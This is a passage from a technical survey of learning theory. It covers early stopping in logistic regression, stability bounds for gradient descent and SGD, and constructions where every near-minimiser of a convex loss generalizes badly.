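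for any $k$, plus a term of order $(\ln n)/n$ if the trace and norm are fixed. For $d$ directions of equal strength, the second theorem gives $d/n$ and the first only $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms. With $\mu_i=i^{-2}$ and a suitable $w^*$ of finite norm, the rates are $n^{-2/3}$ and $n^{-1/2}$.

### Why the stopped weights stay small

The least-squares proofs do not carry over, because they rely on an explicit formula for the path. The curvature of the logistic loss changes as the weights move, so no such formula exists. Wu and colleagues use an inequality that holds for every smooth convex loss. Let $u$ be any weight vector. One step of gradient descent changes the squared distance to $u$ by

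$$\|w_{s+1}-u\|^2-\|w_s-u\|^2=-2\eta\,\nabla\hat L_n(w_s)\cdot(w_s-u)+\eta^2\|\nabla\hat L_n(w_s)\|^2.$$

By convexity, the inner product is at least $\hat L_n(w_s)-\hat L_n(u)$. With a small enough step size, each step also reduces the loss by at least $\frac\eta2\|\nabla\hat L_n(w_s)\|^2$, which takes care of the last term. Adding up $t$ steps from a start at zero gives

$$\|w_t-u\|^2\le\|u\|^2-2\eta t\,\big(\hat L_n(w_t)-\hat L_n(u)\big).$$

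As long as the training loss is above that of $u$, the weights are no further from $u$ than they were at the start. Kanade and colleagues used a similar property of the squared loss.

Let $u=w^*_{(k)}$. One step before stopping, the training loss is above that of $u$, so the weights have norm at most $2\|u\|$. The final step adds at most 1 to the norm. The stopped predictor therefore lies in a ball of radius $2\|u\|+1$, where the empirical and population risks differ by at most a term of order $\|u\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$, up to logarithms. Since the stopped predictor's training loss is no higher than that of $u$, its population risk exceeds that of $u$ by at most twice this bound. The population risk of $u$ exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most half the omitted signal.

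Unlike for large networks, the supremum over a class of predictors is useful here, because gradient descent stops before it leaves a small ball. The second theorem replaces this supremum with a local one, taken only over predictors close to $w^*$.

Neither bound is known to be sharp, and Wu and colleagues say that neither shows the true trade-off between bias and variance. The stopping time is an oracle choice because it depends on the unknown $w^*$. If the goal is a low error rate, a validation set can be used to choose when to stop instead. Each example then has a loss of 0 or 1, so the guarantee for choosing among saved checkpoints applies directly. The logistic loss is unbounded, so applying the guarantee to it also requires a limit on the size of the scores.

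The first theorem's bound on the excess logistic risk still holds whatever the true probabilities are, provided that $w^*$ is defined as the minimiser of the logistic risk and the inputs, rescaled to unit variance, are subgaussian. If the logistic model is misspecified, however, the bound no longer implies anything about calibration or the error rate. Wu and colleagues add that the proof adapts to other convex, smooth losses with bounded slope.

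### Overconfidence at convergence

Suppose a new borrower has a 70% chance of repaying. As the weights grow, a score with the correct sign has these consequences:

| Score | Predicted probability | Expected logistic loss | Squared error of the probability | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.064 | 30% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.0 | 0.090 | 30% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 9.0 | 0.090 | 30% |

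The logistic loss grows in proportion to the score because 30% of such borrowers default, while the model assigns default a probability ever closer to 0. Wu and colleagues' first negative theorem extends this to the whole distribution. If the norm of the weights goes to infinity while their direction converges, the logistic risk goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The proof uses the fact that, with positive probability, a new input has a true label probability not close to 0 or 1 and does not lie on the limiting decision boundary. For each such input, the model's prediction and loss eventually follow the same pattern as for the borrower in the table.

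This applies to gradient descent on every problem in this setting with at least $n$ dimensions, so the best stopping time is always finite. But the harm from training longer grows slowly, because the norm of the weights grows like $\ln t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the scores. Dividing the converged weights by a suitable number could also correct much of the overconfidence without changing the error rate, which depends only on the direction of the weights.

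### The cost of fitting every label

The second negative theorem therefore concerns the error rate of every interpolating classifier, meaning any weight vector that classifies all the training examples correctly. It assumes that only $k$ directions carry signal, that the variance of the true score lies between two positive constants, and that $n$ is at least a constant times $k\ln k$. The total number of dimensions $d$ must be of order $n\ln n$.

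The lower bound arises because the uninformative directions far outnumber the $k$ informative ones. We rescale the inputs so that every direction has variance 1.

1. Because the labels are noisy, any classifier that uses only the informative directions gets a constant fraction of the training examples clearly wrong. With $n$ well above $k\ln k$, this holds for all such classifiers at once.
2. An interpolating classifier has to correct these examples with the uninformative directions. A unit weight vector in those directions can shift all of the affected scores by at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$.
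3. The uninformative part of the weights must therefore be at least of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ relative to the informative part. This tilts the classifier away from the true direction by an angle of at least that order.
4. On new examples, the uninformative directions are pure noise, so the tilt causes errors.

Wu and colleagues state that the resulting excess error rate is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. The last step of their proof supports only $1/\ln n$, because the excess error grows with the square of the small tilt angle $\theta$. The tilt changes the prediction for a fraction of inputs proportional to $\theta$, and for most of those the true probability is within order $\theta$ of one half, so a wrong prediction adds little excess error.

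With either version, an interpolating classifier needs exponentially many examples. For an excess error rate of $\varepsilon$, the weaker version requires $n$ to be at least $e^{c/\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$. Stopped gradient descent needs only about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ examples if $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $\|w^*\|$ stay bounded, because its excess logistic risk is then of order $n^{-1/2}$ and its excess error rate is of order $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms.

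Because the trace is bounded, most of the $n\ln n$ uninformative directions have tiny eigenvalues. This helps early stopping, because gradient descent barely uses those directions before it stops, whereas an interpolating classifier must use them even if that requires very large weights.

The theorem has two limitations. First, it concerns a sequence of problems whose dimension grows with $n$. In a single problem with finitely many dimensions, noisy data eventually become impossible to separate as $n$ grows, and then no interpolating classifier exists. Second, the constants in the proof are tiny. For a true score of variance 1 and a million examples, they give a lower bound on the excess error rate of less than one in a million. The theorem therefore shows how slowly the excess error can fall, but not that it is large at any realistic sample size.

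Wu and colleagues' simulation gives some evidence that the harm appears at ordinary problem sizes. They drew 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, with covariance eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, and set the first 100 true weights to 1 and the rest to zero. The first ten directions hold 95% of the signal. The true weights misclassify about 29% of new examples, so a classifier that separates the training data has to fit roughly 290 labels that disagree with the true weights' predictions. With suitable stopping, the excess logistic risk and the excess error rate were both small, but they grew once gradient descent began to fit all the labels.

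The second negative theorem requires more than 6,900 dimensions for 1,000 examples, so it does not cover this simulation. The simulation is closer to a conjecture in Wu's *Benefits of Early Stopping* that, when the eigenvalues decay, the excess error rate of the maximum-margin classifier stays above a constant independent of $n$.

### When the maximum margin works

Converged gradient descent does better on some other distributions. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) considers two classes whose inputs form clouds around different centres, with many more dimensions than examples. It bounds the error rate of the maximum-margin classifier, and the bound also applies to logistic regression trained to convergence. Several other groups have proved benign overfitting for classification under different assumptions.

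These results are consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, who show that training to convergence does not always give good results. The predicted probabilities still go to 0 or 1, so a practitioner who needs reliable probabilities from noisy labels has good reason to stop early. When the population itself is separable, so that the labels contain no noise, the known risk bounds for gradient descent give no reason to stop early, and the advice of Soudry and colleagues to keep training is safest.

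### Comparison with a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty also keeps the weights finite on separable data. Let $u_\lambda$ minimise $\hat L_n(u)+\frac\lambda2\|u\|^2$, and set $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$. For every smooth convex loss, a small enough step size and every $t$, Wu and colleagues proved that

$$\|w_t-u_\lambda\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\|w_t\|.$$

To prove this, put $u=u_\lambda$ in the inequality for the distance. At the ridge solution the gradient of the loss equals $-\lambda u_\lambda$, so convexity gives $\hat L_n(u_\lambda)-\hat L_n(w_t)\le\lambda u_\lambda\cdot(w_t-u_\lambda)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

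$$\tfrac12\|w_t\|^2+\|u_\lambda\|^2\le2\,u_\lambda\cdot w_t,$$

which is equivalent to the claim. It follows that the norm of $w_t$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of $u_\lambda$, and that the angle between the two is at most $\pi/4$, or 45 degrees.

This result is much weaker than the comparison for least squares, which bounds the ratio of the risks by 1.69. Two linear classifiers whose weight vectors are 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of all inputs if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The theorem shows that stopping early controls the size of the weights much as a ridge penalty does, but the two methods may make different predictions.

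On separable data, the angle shrinks to zero because both paths turn towards the maximum-margin separator. If the training inputs that determine the separator span the same space as all the inputs, $\lambda$ can be chosen for each $t$ so that the distance between the paths also goes to zero, even though both norms go to infinity. Without this condition, the distance can grow without bound. For the inputs $(\gamma,0)$ and $(\gamma,\gamma_2)$ with $0<\gamma_2<\gamma<1$, both labelled $+1$, it grows at least in proportion to $\ln\ln\|w_t\|$ for every choice of $\lambda$. This function grows extremely slowly and is only 2.6 when the norm is a million.

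Whether early stopping or ridge regularization has the better rate for logistic regression is still open. With small changes, Wu and colleagues' risk bounds also hold for ridge regularization, but they are too loose to show which rate is better.

### Basic inequalities

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns the inequality for the distance into a general tool, used as the first step in bounding the risk of stopped algorithms. Statisticians already use a similar inequality, which they call the basic inequality, in the same way for penalised estimators.

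Their risk bounds treat the inputs as fixed and measure the risk $R$ on fresh labels at those inputs. Code the labels as 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the difference between a label and its true probability. The risk is then the training loss plus $\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,w\cdot x_i$. With $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$, the basic inequality gives, for any $u$,

$$R(w_t)-R(u)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,x_i\cdot(w_t-u)+\frac\lambda2\big(\|u\|^2-\|w_t-u\|^2\big).$$

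The first term can be large only if the weights move far from $u$ in a direction that fits the noise. The term $-\frac\lambda2\|w_t-u\|^2$ limits the gain from doing so, and completing the square leaves

$$R(w_t)-R(u)\le\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_ix_i\Big\|^2+\frac\lambda2\|u\|^2.$$

For binary labels, the squared norm on the right averages at most $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/(4n)$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance. Choosing the best $\lambda$ for comparison vectors of norm at most $b$ gives the stopping time and the bound on the expected excess risk:

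$$\eta t=2b\sqrt{\frac{n}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}},\qquad \frac b2\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, a trace of 1 and $b=5$, training stops after 1,000 steps of size 1, and the expected risk is within 0.025 of the lowest attainable with norm at most 5. For comparison, predicting a probability of 50% for every example gives a risk of 0.69.

Unlike the stopping time in Wu and colleagues' theorems, this one depends only on the inputs and on a norm $b$ that the user chooses. The guarantee also doesn't require the labels to follow a logistic model, but it covers only the training inputs and compares the result only with weights of norm at most $b$. If all good predictors have weights of larger norm, the result is compared only with poor predictors.

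Paik and colleagues prove high-probability bounds for linear, logistic and Poisson regression (which predicts counts). When the trace grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $d$, the excess risk is of order $b\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, the same as they obtain for ridge. In experiments on all three models, they found that stopped and penalised solutions behaved similarly, whether there were fewer or more weights than examples.

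The method extends to mirror descent, as does the argument of Kanade and colleagues. One version, exponentiated gradient descent, multiplies the weights by positive factors and rescales them to sum to 1. Its risk bound grows with the dimension $d$ as $\sqrt{\ln d}$ instead of $\sqrt d$, so it remains useful in far higher dimensions when a good predictor of this form exists.

Paik and colleagues describe their bounds as less refined than analyses of particular problems. In well-specified linear regression, for example, plain least squares attains $d/n$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n$ is large. Their derivation uses convexity at every gradient descent step, so it does not extend directly to networks with hidden layers.

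## Convex learning problems where every near-minimiser fails

Least squares and logistic regression have convex training losses, so gradient descent can bring the training loss as close to its lowest value as the user wants. Stochastic convex optimisation is the general theory of learning problems with convex losses. It does not assume a linear predictor or a particular data distribution, so its guarantees cover a wide class of problems, but its counterexamples may not resemble any problem that arises in practice.

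The weights $w$ lie in the unit ball, $\|w\|\le1$, in $d$ dimensions. The loss $\ell(w;z)$ on an example $z$ is convex in $w$ and 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $r$. There are $n$ independent training examples, and the goal is a low population risk $L(w)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w;Z)$. Gradient descent starts at zero and follows

$$w_{t+1}=\Pi\big(w_t-\eta\nabla\hat L_n(w_t)\big),$$

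where $\Pi$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. After $T$ steps the algorithm returns the average of its iterates. The loss may have kinks, as $|w|$ has at zero. At a kink, the algorithm uses a subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches the loss there and lies nowhere above it.

This algorithm's optimisation error is at most $\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{1}{2\eta T}$. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ the bound is $1/\sqrt T$, so 10,000 steps of size 0.01 come within 0.01 of the minimum in any number of dimensions. Since minimisation is easy, any difference in population risk between the ERM and a trained estimator is purely statistical.

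In the worst case, the largest gap between the empirical and population risks over the whole ball is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so bounding it does not help when $d$ exceeds $n$. A guarantee that does not depend on $d$ has to use properties of the algorithm.

### How far one example can move the weights

Algorithmic stability measures how little the output of training changes when we replace one training example. If a replacement never moves the returned weights by more than a distance $s$, the expected generalization gap is at most $s$.

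To prove this, let $A(S)$ be the weights that the algorithm returns on the training set $S$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh example $z_i'$.

1. The loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$ has the same expectation as the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$, because $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same distribution and each belongs to the corresponding training set.
2. The weights $A(S^{(i)})$ and $A(S)$ are at most $s$ apart and the loss is 1-Lipschitz, so their losses on $z_i'$ differ by at most $s$.
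3. The example $z_i'$ is new to $A(S)$, so the expected loss of $A(S)$ on it is the population risk.

Averaging over $i$ gives the claim. This holds on average over training sets. Versions that hold with high probability add only logarithmic factors and a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the ERM's excess risk can fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) describes the effort to prove a $1/n$ rate with high probability in that case.

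We still have to bound $s$ for gradient descent. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the weight vectors the algorithm reaches after $t$ steps on two training sets that differ in one example. At any point, the two empirical gradients differ by at most $2/n$, because only one of the $n$ terms differs and each example's gradient has length at most 1.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, solved the smooth case, in which the gradient changes by at most $\beta r$ when the weights move by $r$. If $\eta\le2/\beta$, a gradient step on the same convex function never pushes two points further apart. In one dimension, for example, the right-hand point has the larger slope and so moves towards the left-hand one, by at most twice the distance between them. The distance can therefore grow only through the replaced example:

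$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+\frac{2\eta}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_T\le\frac{2\eta T}{n}.$$

The same bound holds on average for SGD, which picks the replaced example with probability $1/n$ at each step and then adds at most $2\eta$ to the distance between the two runs. If the loss is also strongly convex, with curvature at least $\gamma$, each step pulls the runs together, and Hardt and colleagues proved a bound of $2/(\gamma n)$ that holds however long training lasts. They also proved a weaker bound for non-convex losses, and theorists have applied it to neural networks.

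### Losses with kinks

Two gradient descent runs on the same loss can move apart if the loss has a kink. For example, with the loss $|w|$ and step size $\eta = 0.1$, the slopes at $0.001$ and $-0.001$ are $1$ and $-1$, so one step moves these points to $-0.099$ and $0.099$, and their distance grows from $0.002$ to $0.198$. If every step could add almost $2\eta$ to the distance, the bound after $T$ steps would be $2\eta T$, which is useless.

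Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that convexity prevents such steady growth. For a convex function with subgradients $g$ at $w$ and $g'$ at $w'$, the inner product $(g-g')\cdot(w-w')$ is never negative. A step on a shared loss can thus change the difference $w-w'$ sideways or shrink it, but any growth comes from the squared length of the step. Expanding the square and adding the effect of the replaced example gives

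$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+4\eta^2+\frac{4\eta}{n}\,\delta_t.$$

Let $D$ be the largest distance during training. Adding up the steps gives $D^2\le4\eta^2T+\frac{4\eta T}{n}D$, and solving this quadratic inequality gives

$$D\le2\eta\sqrt T+\frac{4\eta T}{n}.$$

The new term $2\eta\sqrt T$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Bassily and colleagues also proved that both terms are unavoidable, up to constants, when the dimension is high enough. In their example, nearly every data point has the loss $\max\{0,w_1,\dots,w_d\}$, which is already minimal at the origin. A rare data point has a loss whose tiny slope pushes all coordinates slightly above zero. Gradient descent stays at the origin if the sample lacks this point. If the sample contains it, each later step lowers a different coordinate by about $\eta$. These steps are perpendicular, so after $T$ of them the weights are about $\eta\sqrt T$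 from the origin. The weights learned with and without the rare point predict equally well, however, so an unstable algorithm need not overfit.

### Choosing the step size and the stopping time

The expected excess risk is at most the expected generalization gap plus the expected optimisation error. The remaining term, the ERM's training loss minus the lowest possible risk, is at most zero on average, since the ERM fits the sample at least as well as the best weights do. Together the bounds give

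$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess risk}]\le2\eta\sqrt T+\frac{4\eta T}{n}+\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{1}{2\eta T}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ examples, $T=10^8$ steps and $\eta=10^{-6}$, $\eta\sqrt T$, $\eta T/n$ and $1/(\eta T)$ all equal 0.01, and $\eta$ is negligible. With the constants included, the bound is 0.065. If training stops after $10^6$ steps instead, the optimisation term alone is 0.5. After $10^{10}$ steps, the two stability terms add up to 4.2, although losses within the ball cannot differ by more than 2.

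In general, $T=n^2$ and $\eta=n^{-3/2}$ give an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. A smaller $T$ cannot give this rate, because keeping the optimisation error this small requires $\eta T$ to be at least of order $\sqrt n$, while stability requires $\eta\sqrt T$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and together these conditions give $\sqrt T\ge n$. With the more usual tuning for minimising the training loss, $T=n$ and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the term $2\eta\sqrt T$ equals 2 and the bound is vacuous. Smooth losses don't have this term, so the usual tuning gives order $1/\sqrt n$ as long as $\eta\le2/\beta$.

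### One pass of SGD

One-pass SGD reaches the same accuracy with far less computation. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) presents it as a method that minimises the population risk directly, because, as in least squares, the gradient on each new example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $L$. The proof tracks the squared distance to the best weights $w^*$ in the ball, much as for logistic regression. That squared distance starts at no more than 1, projection onto the ball cannot increase it, and the squared length of each step adds at most $\eta^2$. Adding up the $n$ steps gives, for the average $\bar w$ of the iterates,

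$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\bar w)-L(w^*)]\le\frac{1}{2\eta n}+\frac\eta2=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension. With 10,000 examples it is 0.01, and SGD computes 10,000 gradients. Gradient descent with $T=n^2$ computes $10^{12}$ gradients to get a guarantee of the same order. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved in 1983 that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate than $1/\sqrt n$.

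The derivation does not involve the training loss, which SGD can leave high. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed a problem in which one-pass SGD has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, but its training loss stays above the minimum by a constant. The returned weights do much worse on the examples they were trained on than on new ones.

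In this problem, an example is a vector $z$ of zeros and ones, with ones very rare, and its loss is essentially the length of the vector with coordinates $z_kw_k$. An additional term, close to zero everywhere, makes SGD change, at each step, a coordinate that was 1 in all earlier examples and is 0 in all later ones. Such coordinates exist by chance if the dimension is large enough. Each change raises the loss on every earlier example, and no later example has a gradient that would undo it. After the last step, the loss on the $j$th example is about $\eta\sqrt{n-j}$, which for $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ averages about two thirds over the examples. A new example almost always has zeros in all the changed coordinates, so its loss is close to zero.

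Stability and uniform convergence both bound the generalization gap, so neither can explain why SGD succeeds here. The original construction needs a dimension exponential in $n$, but later papers reduced the required dimension to order $n^2$ and then to almost linear in $n$.

The argument for SGD ends with the first pass. When an example comes round again, the current weights already depend on it, and its gradient is no longer unbiased. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ a second pass can raise the excess risk from order $1/\sqrt n$ to a constant. For any number of passes from two to $n$, the worst-case excess risk is of order

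$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T,$$

where $T$ now counts single-example steps. The best fixed step size makes this $T^{-1/4}$, so two passes give order $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples, and only after $n$ passes is the guarantee back at $n^{-1/2}$. In the worst case, then, stopping after exactly one pass is the best choice by far. The order of the examples does not matter. Even SGD that samples with replacement, which Koren and colleagues proved to be optimal after $n$ steps, can overfit after about $n\log n$. All of these lower bounds need losses with sharp changes of slope, and the corresponding question for smooth losses is open.

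### Empirical risk minimisers and standard gradient descent

The simplest example of a bad ERM comes from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and his coauthors. Each coordinate of an example $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is $\sum_kz_kw_k^2$. With 10 examples and 5,000 dimensions, about five coordinates are 0 in all 10 examples. Setting $w_k$ to 1 for one of these coordinates and to 0 for all others gives a training loss of zero but a population risk of $\tfrac12$. The origin is also an ERM, and it has zero loss on every possible example.

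This example needs a dimension exponential in $n$. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced it to order $n$ by replacing the coordinates with exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, in *The sample complexity of ERMs in stochastic convex optimization*, proved the matching upper bound. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case excess risk of an ERM is

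$$\frac dn+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With a million examples and 1,000 weights, both terms are 0.001, while the uniform convergence bound $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.03. The worst-case rate guarantees nothing when there are more weights than examples.

A bad ERM may exist that no sensible algorithm would find. In the coin-flip example, gradient descent from zero never leaves the origin. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, constructed problems where gradient descent does reach a bad solution, by combining bad minimisers with the kind of instability that Bassily and colleagues had found. A tiny slope that depends on the sample moves gradient descent towards the coordinates that are 0 in every training example. With $T=n$ and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, gradient descent can end with a constant excess risk, and reaching an excess risk of $\varepsilon$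 in every problem takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is $10^8$ steps, as in the worked example, while SGD needs about $10^4$.

Amir and colleagues still needed a dimension exponential in $n$, which left open whether gradient descent might get by with a number of examples logarithmic in $d$. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, ruled this out with a construction in about $n^2$ dimensions. It uses many separate copies of Feldman's construction, and gradient descent takes a single step in each. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, brought the dimension down to order $n$. For $T$ up to order $d^3$, he proved that the excess risk can be at least a constant times

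$$\min\Big\{\frac dn,1\Big\}\cdot\min\{\eta\sqrt T,1\}.$$

With the standard step size $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ and $T$ up to order $n^{3/2}$, gradient descent has a worst-case rate of $d/n+1/\sqrt n$, the same as an arbitrary ERM.

These are the worst-case results when $d$ is at least a large enough multiple of $n$, with the cost for 10,000 examples:

| Method | Step size | Excess risk | Gradients computed |
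|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one pass | $n^{-1/2}$ | order $n^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
| SGD, two passes | $n^{-1/2}$ | constant | $2\times10^4$ |
| GD, $n$ steps | $n^{-1/2}$ | constant | $10^8$ |
| GD, $n^2$ steps | $n^{-3/2}$ | order $n^{-1/2}$ | $10^{12}$ |

In least squares, too, one-pass SGD can beat gradient descent by a large factor, but there the reverse can also happen.

A ridge penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ makes the training objective strongly convex. Its exact minimiser has excess risk of order $\frac{1}{\lambda n}+\lambda$, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$. But the penalty does not save computing time. Amir and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the penalised objective, with the usual step sizes for such objectives, still needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps in the worst case, because it has to minimise the objective very accurately.

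### A problem with no good near-minimiser

In Feldman's construction some ERMs fail, but the origin is an ERM that predicts well. It is therefore possible that typical near-minimisers predict well and that gradient descent was merely steered to an exception. Shalev-Shwartz and his coauthors constructed a problem whose only ERM predicts poorly, but its dimension is exponential in $n$, and some solutions with exponentially small optimisation error still predict well. Feldman asked whether a problem with a unique, bad ERM exists in a dimension linear in $n$.

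*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that every empirical risk minimiser can fail, and extends the result to approximate minimisers. Call a model an ε-ERM if its empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and let $\varepsilon$ be a certain constant times $n^{-3/2}$. For every sample size $n$, there is a problem in $d=6n$ dimensions where, with probability at least $\tfrac12$ over the sample, every ε-ERM has an excess risk above a positive constant. With 10,000 examples, the problem has 60,000 weights and $n^{-3/2}=10^{-6}$. One-pass SGD still has an excess risk of at most order $1/\sqrt n$, since its guarantee covers every convex problem.

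An example in their problem is just a number $i$, drawn evenly from 1 to $2n$. A sample of $n$ examples misses at least half of these numbers, and about 61% on average. The weights have two parts, a code part $a$ with $4n$ coordinates and a message part $b$ with $2n$. The loss combines three ingredients:

- **A trap.** An error-correcting code assigns to every pattern $v$ of $2n$ plus and minus signs a codeword $G(v)$, a unit vector with $4n$ coordinates, so that any two codewords point in clearly different directions. The loss on example $i$ contains the larger of a fixed floor and the highest inner product of $a$ with any codeword whose pattern has a plus in position $i$. Now take the pattern with a minus at every number in the sample and a plus everywhere else. Moving $a$ a suitable distance towards its codeword leaves the loss on the sample at the floor but raises the loss on every number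 outside it.
- **A record of the sample.** A linear term in $b$ pushes the message part towards that same pattern, so $b$ encodes which numbers the sample contains.
- **A link.** The loss also contains $\max\{p(a,b),0\}$ with
$$p(a,b)=\max_v\big\{\gamma_1\,v\cdot b-\gamma_2\,G(v)\cdot a\big\}.$$
Because $\gamma_2$ is much smaller than $\gamma_1$, the pattern that attains the maximum is the one recorded in $b$. The cheapest way to reduce $p$ further is then to move $a$ towards that pattern's codeword, which is the bad one.

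The link is the main new idea. It maps the recorded sample to the matching bad direction, and it is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. A random linear term alone could not single out the bad codeword, because that codeword depends on the sample and the average of linear losses is nearly the same on the sample as on the population.

Small ridge terms give the training loss a curvature of at least $\lambda$, so the minimiser is unique and every ε-ERM lies within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$ of it. With $\lambda$ of order $n^{-3/2}$ and $\varepsilon$ a small multiple of $n^{-3/2}$, this distance is a small constant, so every ε-ERM is also in the bad region.

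For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the constant excess risk given by the proof is less than 0.006, even for the exact ERM. SGD's bound of $1/\sqrt n$ falls below that only with more than about 28,000 examples, so the theorem does not show that SGD does better at smaller sample sizes.

A good near-minimiser always exists if we allow a larger optimisation error. The ridge-penalised minimiser and gradient descent with $T=n^2$ both come within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the lowest training loss and predict well on every convex problem. For 10,000 examples, training to within 0.01 of the minimum can therefore be safe, while training to within a small multiple of $10^{-6}$ can be harmful. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between these two levels of error.

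The effect weakens as the curvature $\lambda$ increases. For $\lambda$ between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, the ERM's excess risk can provably be of order $1/(\lambda n^{3/2})$, while the known upper bound is $1/(\lambda n)$.

### Training for too long

Gradient descent eventually becomes a near-minimiser, so it fails on this problem if it runs long enough. Its optimisation error is of order $\eta+1/(\eta T)$, and with small steps this drops to $n^{-3/2}$ once $\eta T$ reaches $n^{3/2}$. Burla and Livni also analysed the path before that point. For every $\eta$ below 1 and every $T$ with $\eta T>\sqrt n$, there is a problem in $6n$ dimensions where the excess risk is at least a constant times

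$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{3/2}}},\,1\Big\}.$$

Livni's earlier lower bound contains the factor $\eta\sqrt T$, which is at least as large as the corresponding factor in the new bound when $\eta\ge n^{-3/2}$, so the new bound matters for smaller steps. If the step size shrinks while the training time $t=\eta T$ stays fixed, $\eta\sqrt T$ goes to zero, and so does the old bound. Earlier proofs that gradient descent overfits in this regime required a number of steps exponential in $n$.

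For 10,000 examples and very small steps, with all constants set to 1, the worst-case excess risk lies between these bounds:

| Training time $t=\eta T$ | Lower bound | Upper bound $t/n+1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | no information |

The bounds agree up to a constant at $t=\sqrt n$, the best stopping time for a guarantee that covers every problem, but differ at later times. At $t=n$ the upper bound is vacuous, while the lower bound is $n^{-1/4}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The bounds therefore leave open Livni's question of whether gradient descent can generalize in any dimension when $\eta T$ is of order $n$ or more.

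### The objection that these are worst cases

Burla and Livni show that one convex problem has only bad near-minimisers, but they note that this does not mean most convex problems do. The loss in their construction contains a maximum over $2^{2n}$ codewords, designed to turn a record of the sample into a harmful direction, and no practitioner would train on it.

They reply that the algorithms they want to explain have worst-case guarantees. One-pass SGD, ridge-penalised minimisation and gradient descent with small steps succeed on every convex problem, including this one. Since SGD succeeds even where all typical near-minimisers of a convex loss predict badly, its success can't be due to typical near-minimisers predicting well, and the explanation must lie in the algorithm. They are arguing against a proposal from research on neural networks, where Chiang and colleagues asked how well a randomly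 chosen set of weights would predict if it fitted the training data. In stochastic convex optimisation, choosing at random among near-minimisers can fail even though learning is possible.

The reply is convincing for explanations that are meant to cover all convex problems. For particular losses and data, most near-minimisers could still be good. If a linear predictor has weights and inputs of bounded norm, and the loss is a Lipschitz function of its score, the empirical and population risks are close for all such weights at once. Every near-minimiser within the norm bound then predicts nearly as well as the best weights within it, in any dimension. The bounds for stopped logistic regression rely on this property, and the constructions here work only because their losses lack it. Burla and Livni's lower bounds also do not apply to smooth losses, and they leave open whether the same failure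 can occur for them.

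## Wide networks that stay close to their starting weights

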